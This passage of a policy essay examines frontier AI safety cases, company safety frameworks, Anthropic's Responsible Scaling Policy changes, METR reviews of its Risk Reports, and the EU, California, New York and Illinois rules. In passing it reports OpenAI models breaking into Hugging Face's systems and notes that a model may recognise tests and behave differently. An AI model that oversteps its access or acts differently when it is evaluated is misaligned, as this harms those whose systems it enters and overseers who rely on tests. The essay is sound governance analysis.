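A safety case brings the limit, the tests and the reasoning together in one argument. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four parts:

- The scope specifies the system, its users and its safeguards.
- The objectives state what counts as safe enough. In their illustration, the yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below 1 in 10 million.
- The arguments explain why the system meets those objectives.
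- The evidence supports the arguments, for example with test results and expert reviews.

Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which Schuett co-authored, details how to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It uses an "inability" argument, which holds that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards. The paper breaks the main claim down until tests can support each part.

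The developer begins with risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person with technical skills but no hacking expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer picks the easiest attacks, reasoning that a model that cannot help with those will probably not help with harder ones. It then chooses proxy tasks, such as "capture the flag" exercises, in which participants break into a practice system to find hidden data. The claim holds if the model does not help the non-expert do as well as a cybersecurity apprentice.

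Each step depends on an assumption, for instance that the exercises resemble real attacks. The template requires the developer to write down these assumptions, along with "defeaters", which are reasons the evidence might not support a claim. A reviewer who disagrees can then point to the exact step that fails.

New kinds of attack are harder to deal with, because nobody can test for a method that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a response plan. This part of the argument relies on the company noticing and reacting in time, and no longer on the model being unable to do harm. A company cannot do that effectively after releasing a model for download, since it cannot recall the copies.

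Goemans and colleagues also decline to put a number on acceptable risk. They say that connecting test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that does not yet exist. The limit of 1 in 10 million is therefore an example of a possible objective, but no developer could currently show that it had met this limit.

An inability argument also stops working as models improve. A developer could hardly use one for the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards contain the models or that the models reliably behave well, and both are harder to prove than a low test score.

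The most direct criticism of this work comes from Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), specialists in safety engineering and law. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they fault both of the safety case papers that Schuett co-wrote for borrowing too little from established industries. Engineers in those industries, they say, build a safety case from the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of use, whereas AI researchers mostly write about the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft's safety depends on careful choices throughout its design as well as on successful test flights. They also criticise the hacking template for supporting its claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough.

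Goemans and colleagues had already conceded part of this criticism by saying that they were concentrating on release decisions and that earlier decisions mattered too. The criticism is still serious because Schuett recommends safety cases partly on the grounds that other industries use them, and that reason weakens if the AI version leaves out much of what those industries do. Feakins and colleagues support Schuett's general programme, since they want AI developers to work more closely with safety engineers, but they reject much of how he and others have carried it out.

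A more fundamental criticism of safety cases predates frontier AI and was not directed at Schuett. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who helped develop STPA, and others have argued that safety cases give false assurance because good ones are very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues, who report this criticism, reply that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but admit that there is little empirical evidence. There is also little empirical evidence for internal audit.

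### Measuring risk against competitors

Companies can avoid some of these difficulties by estimating marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, or a competitor's latest model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief Schuett co-wrote as Jonas Freund, examined which baselines companies had chosen. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

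The reasoning is plausible in a narrow case. If terrorists can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, one company's strict safeguards may protect nobody. But Williams and colleagues point out that the company would have to know that the other model is as capable, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would not raise total risk. For misuse, the last condition holds only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The condition is even less likely to hold for accidents, because a second chatbot that gives the same dangerous health advice as the first exposes more people to it.

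Total risk can climb even if each comparison is accurate. In the example with 20 attempts a year, suppose that each company accepts a model that makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the best model already available. These small increases multiply, so after nine such releases an attack is about 5.2 times as likely to succeed as without AI, which is over the ceiling. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. They also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one company drops its safeguards and others follow to avoid losing business.

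In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI tried to limit this by promising to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These promises slow the decline in standards but do not stop it, because a company can stay slightly better than a rival whose standards keep falling. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks that a model adds beyond those from existing tools, but it too has warned of "risk creep".

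If companies compared every new model with the same fixed baseline, they would see the risk accumulate. Using marginal risk makes estimation easier, but companies would still need a ceiling on total risk to know when to stop. *Responsible Scaling*, the think tank IAPS's critique of Anthropic's original policy, recommends such absolute limits, informed by what other industries tolerate.

### The objection that AI is too different

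Critics can argue that these problems all arise because the borrowed methods were made for a different kind of machine. A nuclear operator can use records of past failures to work out how often a pump breaks, and combine such figures to estimate the chance of an accident. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and a developer may replace a model before anyone has learned much about how it fails.

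The risk from a general-purpose model is also harder to estimate than the risk from a pump, which has one function. People use the model for millions of tasks, so analysts cannot list every way it might cause harm, and it may have abilities that its developer has not discovered. Criminals look for weaknesses the analysts missed and change their methods when a defence works. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. In that case, more testing could make the developer more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

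Ziosi and colleagues support much of this. They report that data on rare, severe risks are sparse, and that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision. They also find no agreed way to add up risks as different as cyberattacks, deaths and discrimination, so a company could judge each risk acceptable without knowing whether the model's overall risk is acceptable. They describe these as problems in the field rather than criticisms of Schuett, whose work they cite in support.

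Schuett and his co-authors have conceded much of this, including that older safety case methods do not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. They reply that companies should combine several techniques and add tests designed for AI, and that even an imperfect safety case makes people reason more carefully. Another reply is that a company cannot avoid judging a risk by refusing to estimate it, because releasing a model means deciding that the risk is acceptable. If the company has written down its reasons, outsiders can at least find the mistakes.

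That is a better defence of explicit reasoning than of the numbers. The objection is strongest against numerical risk thresholds that would decide a release automatically, and against the Delphi forecasts and likelihood scores that would feed them. It also seriously weakens inability arguments, which depend on tests revealing all of a model's important capabilities. It applies less to bow ties and STPA because they do not need probabilities, though neither can protect against a cause that nobody has imagined.

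Estimates may improve with recent work, described by Ziosi and colleagues, in which researchers broke nine types of cyberattack into steps, estimated how much AI helps with each step, and combined the results. Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in could also begin to supply the missing record, but only if companies report them, and public databases of AI incidents still rely on voluntary reports.

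## How company safety frameworks became law

In early 2023, neither the EU nor any American state required AI companies to publish a safety framework or report serious incidents. By December 2026, California required both from the largest developers, the EU had similar rules, and New York and Illinois were about to follow. In his 2023 survey, Schuett assumed that company practice would become law in roughly this way.

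Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, many more companies promised to publish one. According to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, twelve companies have kept that promise and six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, have not.

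### Grading the frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed a way for outsiders to judge companies' safety frameworks. One aim was to let regulators practise making such judgements before the law required them to. The rubric has seven criteria, and 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete.

| Criterion | Question for the grader | Examples of indicators |
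|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? | Causal reasoning, empirical evidence, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Technical difficulty, skills, resources |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Clear ownership, incentives, monitoring |
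| Empowerment | Can the responsible staff do their work? | Access to resources, autonomy |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity, completeness, stated rationales |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert reviews, audits of implementation |

Each criterion gets a grade from A, where only marginal improvements are possible, to F, where almost every part needs work. In the biology test example, a grader assessing robustness might ask whether the company acts at a score of 50 to leave a margin below its threshold of 60. A grader assessing compliance might ask whether the research lead's bonus depends on launching on time.

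Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the grades: a survey of independent experts, a Delphi study or an audit. A survey is cheapest, but the experts would have to guess at bonuses and staffing, which companies rarely publish, while an auditor with confidential access could find out. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, that neighbouring grades may be hard to tell apart, and that a poor grade does not show a company what to promise instead. They did not grade any real framework.

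In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, used a more detailed method to score twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* shows Schuett's influence. It builds on the rubric's case for public grading and says that many of its own criteria include practices that experts supported in his 2023 survey.

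Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on every criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal without devising new provisions.

The gap was widest in risk governance, where the median score was 20% and a company that copied the best provisions would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. The SaferAI researchers suggest that governance can draw on precedents from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. This supports Schuett's view that risk governance is the easiest place to start borrowing from other industries.

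The scores measure how closely a company's document matches an ideal taken from older industries, not how dangerous the company is or even whether it follows the document. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on hacking tests, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

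### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the original RSP, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, and to pause development and deployment if it could not introduce them in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause.

Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem. It argues that if it alone slows down, less careful developers will take the lead and the world will be no safer. Anthropic (2026) also reported that its thresholds had been much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies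 finished.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry. The policy also adds a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding safety goals, and public Risk Reports, due every three to six months. Each report estimates the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains why the company is going ahead with them.

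In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund (Schuett's current name) say they were rather negative about the update at first, mainly because dropping the promise makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering models that the company uses internally but has not released. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice".

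They still have several criticisms:

- Other companies may use the update as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent.
- If collective action is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.
- Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases very capable models.
- Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

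Their favourable verdict depends on the assumption that Anthropic would have broken its promise. That may be realistic, but even a promise that a company might eventually break can influence its behaviour, because breaking a promise in public is embarrassing. Williams and Freund accept that the old commitment made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. Some people had also relied on the commitment. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the RSP, unlike vaguer promises, was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

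Anthropic's experience also supports Schuett's warning that the cost of a pause would distort staff's judgement. The company now says its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

### Pausing together

Schuett had already worked on the collective action problem. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that developers stop together:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
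2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The paper describes four versions of the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with one another, hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails, or pause because the law requires it.

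Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to pausing schemes that depend on agreements between companies. Competitors that agree to stop developing or selling a product may be illegally restricting competition, even if their motive is safety. Purely voluntary pauses carry less legal risk, but no company can be sure that the others will join in. A legal duty to pause solves both problems, so the collective action argument supports regulation.

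The scheme also needs tests with clear results, which are hard to get, as Anthropic's biology tests show. Rivals would be reluctant to halt their work because another company's model scored 58 or 62 on a test they did not design. Sharing such news is also unpopular, and notifying other labs before deployment ranked last of the 50 practices in the 2023 survey.

### The first tests of the Risk Reports

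The Risk Reports have revealed information that Anthropic could have kept private. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations for the eleven months ending in April 2026. The gap was still open when Williams and Freund, who could not have known about it, wrote that Anthropic's existing protections remained in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had doubted the value of such reports, wrote that he had been wrong and, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the new one "very cool".

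The same report showed the limits of letting a company describe its own risks. It covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters because each model could help build a more dangerous successor before safeguards are ready. Version 3.0 of the RSP had set a threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, but Anthropic revised it before August.

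The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two but adding that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, the evaluation organisation, read both versions and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought the public report would have been more informative if it had described the speed-up as "roughly two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

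A separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at later models. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their baseline is more recent than the one in version 3.0 of the RSP, so their figure does not by itself show whether Anthropic had crossed that version's threshold. Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had.

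The difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" is small, and Anthropic gave METR the documents that revealed it. But it affected the most important number, and only a reader with access to the private version could have noticed it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up, so the public still has to trust METR's judgement. The terms for such reviews have improved somewhat. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an October review of another section of the August report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), though it redacted nothing. In November METR had the right to tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted material.

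### Principles first, rules later

If voluntary promises are too weak, legislators have to decide how specific to make the requirements for companies. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) distinguish principles, which state a goal, from rules, which state the required behaviour. For example, a principle might require frontier AI systems to be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities by following a particular protocol.

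Suppose a law required at least two weeks of testing before every release. The company that tested its model's biology skills for two days would have broken it, and a regulator could establish that from the dates alone. But another company could comply by running poor tests for two weeks, and the rule might be obsolete within a year. If the law instead required companies to understand their models' dangerous abilities before release, a regulator could object to poor tests of any length. But the regulator would need staff who could recognise a poor test, and companies would be less sure in advance what they had to do.

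Rules work best when regulators know which behaviour is safe and expect that knowledge to last. Principles suit a field where methods change quickly and nobody yet knows which method is best. Most laws mix the two, and Schuett and colleagues recommend choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement. Legislators can also leave details to a regulator or to a body that writes voluntary standards.

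Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles for frontier AI, with regulators and third parties closely supervising how companies apply them. They say governments should urgently build expertise and add rules as knowledge grows. This advice assumes that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's methods than at prescribing their own. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may reasonably want more rules from the start.

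One objection is that a vague principle lets each company define its own compliance. A developer could call its two-day test adequate and write a long document explaining why. Schuett and colleagues share this worry to some extent, since they also assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. Their answer is supervision, where the company proposes a method but somebody else decides whether it is good enough.

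That answer depends on how capable the supervisor is, and the same paper assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. METR needed private documents and help from company researchers to challenge one number. A regulator without similar access and skill would mostly have to accept what companies told it, and a crude rule about testing time might then protect the public better. Schuett's proposal requires governments to pay for the supervision as well as adopt the principles.

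### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act contains two sets of duties that relate to Schuett's work. Article 9 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and not to frontier models as such. Providers must continuously identify, estimate and evaluate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system. The remaining risk must be acceptable, though the Act does not define an acceptable level. The provider of the recruitment software, for instance, would have to consider whether the software might wrongly reject older applicants, and would have to keep checking after employers started using it.

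In *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), Schuett analysed a draft of Article 9, explaining what each requirement meant and how authorities could enforce it. He hoped to help providers comply and to inform the technical standards that would fill in the details. Those standards have taken longer than planned. Article 9 was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

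Other articles of the Act cover general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, providers of these models have had to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires a safety framework and a report on each model.

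Commitment 8 of the code is the closest match in any of these laws to Schuett's proposals for risk governance. It asks companies to assign four kinds of responsibility:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees risk.
- Executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run the activities that create the risk.
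- A head of internal audit or similar person gives the board assurance that the process works.

Apart from the board's oversight, this is the three lines model, though it is not called that. The drafters did not necessarily take it from Schuett, since auditors and banks were using the model long before he applied it to AI.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and to protect whistleblowers. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law does not require an arrangement like the one in Commitment 8. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. It is the first state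 law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Schuett's proposal | EU code of practice | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required | Required, public | Required, public | Required, public |
| Separate risk owners, risk managers and internal audit | Commitment 8 | Not prescribed | Not prescribed | Not prescribed |
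| Regular audits by outsiders | Outside assurance where appropriate | Not required | Not required | Annual, from 2028 |

Williams and Freund write that company frameworks served as a foundation for the Californian, New York and EU rules. Anthropic says more cautiously that the frameworks' principles helped to inform those rules. Both have an interest in that account, but the rules plainly resemble the frameworks, which is some evidence that the frameworks influenced them. Schuett studied company frameworks and tried to improve them, but he did not invent them.

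California's approach also strengthens the objection about vague principles. SB 53 requires a developer to do what its own framework promises, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but does not directly require it to keep risk at an acceptable level. A company therefore takes on less legal risk if it promises little or keeps its promises vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

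Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. The SaferAI researchers compared it with the RSP then in force and scored the RSP because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic can thus keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary document that it is free to revise. The RSP had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.
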